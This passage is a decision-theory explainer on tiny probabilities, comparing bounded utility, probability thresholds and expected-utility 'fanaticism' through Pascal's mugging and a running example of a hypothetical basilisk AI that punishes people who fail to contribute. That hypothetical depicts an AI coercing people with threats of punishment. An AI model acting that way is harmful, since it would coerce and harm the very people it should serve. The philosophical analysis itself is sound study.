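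### Three responses to tiny probabilities

Two people might both think they would lose 150 by contributing. One gives the basilisk a probability of 0.001 and thinks its punishment would be 1,000,000. The other gives it one chance in a trillion and thinks its punishment would be 1,000 trillion. The expected punishment is 1,000 for both. The table shows what each person should do under three rules if there is no rival AI.

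| Rule | Probability 0.001 | One chance in a trillion |
|---|---|---|
| No loss counts for more than 10,000,000 | Contribute | Refuse |
| Ignore probabilities below one in a million | Contribute | Refuse |
| Follow expected utility without limits | Contribute | Contribute |

The first rule bounds how good or bad any outcome can be, so the second person's expected loss is at most 0.00001. But the rule causes a problem near the bound. If losses add up only until they reach 10,000,000, someone already facing ten punishments of 1,000,000 has no reason to avoid an eleventh. A smoother function would give her only a weak reason.

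Razdan, in *Bounding the Long Tail*, an unreviewed preprint about protecting AI agents from muggings, adds that it isn't obviously irrational to value each further unit of something as much as the last. Choosing a bound because it avoids awkward results means adjusting one's values to suit a theory. The bound would also have to be very low to change the first person's choice. She should refuse only if it is below 150,000, meaning that no fate could be more than a thousand times as bad as the cost of contributing.

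The second rule treats sufficiently small probabilities as zero. Bradley Monton defended it in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). In one of his examples, a stranger hands you a baby and says that torturing it will prevent terrible suffering in a distant galaxy. The claim is almost certainly false, but if the stranger mentions enough victims, torturing the baby may have the higher expected utility. Someone who ignores tiny probabilities can refuse without working out how many victims would be enough.

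Such a rule needs a threshold, and the economist Kenneth Arrow thought any fixed one would be arbitrary. A fixed threshold can also eliminate every possibility. In a lottery with ten million tickets, a threshold of one in a million would eliminate every ticket, even though one of them will win. Nicholas Smith's version avoids this by letting the threshold vary between decisions and never setting it higher than the probability of the most likely outcome.

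The answer can still depend on how finely someone divides the possibilities. Hiller and Hasan's mugger points out that he might knock Pascal out at any of countless moments in the next few seconds, and that each one is very improbable. Someone could likewise divide the basilisk into 2,000 possible designs, each with a probability of one in two million. A person who applied the rule in the table to each design separately would ignore them all, although their combined probability is 0.001.

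Razdan proposes a less arbitrary threshold, the probability that one's own reasoning has failed completely. If a hypothesis is less likely than that, evidence that seems to support it is more likely to be a symptom of the failure. This assumes that such a failure would explain the evidence as well as the hypothesis does, but often it wouldn't. Razdan suggests a probability of one in ten billion or less for a well-designed AI. For a person it would be higher, and it would depend on what counted as complete failure. Someone who included every way of being badly confused about decision theory might put it above one in a thousand and dismiss the basilisk. By the same rule, though, she might dismiss a one-in-a-thousand risk of dying in an operation, which most patients would want to know about.

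Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) defends taking long-shot gambles, as the third rule requires. "Fanaticism" is the view that a tiny probability of a large enough good is better than a modest good for certain. One of the paper's arguments starts with a choice between saving one life for certain and a 99 per cent chance of saving a hundred. Most people would accept the gamble. Each further step cuts the probability by 1 per cent of its current value and multiplies the number of lives by a hundred. Each step looks like an improvement, but after about 2,750 steps the chance of saving anybody is around one in a trillion. If each gamble is better than the one before, the last is better than saving one life for certain. To avoid this conclusion, a person has to reject some step at which the probability barely falls and the benefit becomes a hundred times larger. A strict probability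 threshold does this at the step where the probability falls below it.

A person who maximizes expected utility even when probabilities are very small can be swayed by anyone willing to make up a large enough payoff. Razdan notes that a promise can reverse any preference this way, even if the person who makes it never has to keep it. The second person in the table needs Wilkinson's argument, but the first doesn't, because a probability of 0.001 is the kind of risk that people insure against. The second person also has to consider every other equally improbable AI.

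That may leave her with no answer. She could list possible AIs endlessly, beginning with the one in the running example, with each half as likely as the one before and threatening a punishment twice as bad. The first punishes refusers, the second punishes contributors, and they continue to alternate. Each AI raises or lowers the expected gain from contributing by 1,000, so the running total alternates between 1,000 and 0 and never settles. She should contribute if she stops counting after an odd number of AIs and refuse if she stops after an even number. To get a stable answer, she needs either a limit on how bad a punishment can be or a reason to think the probabilities fall faster than the punishments grow.
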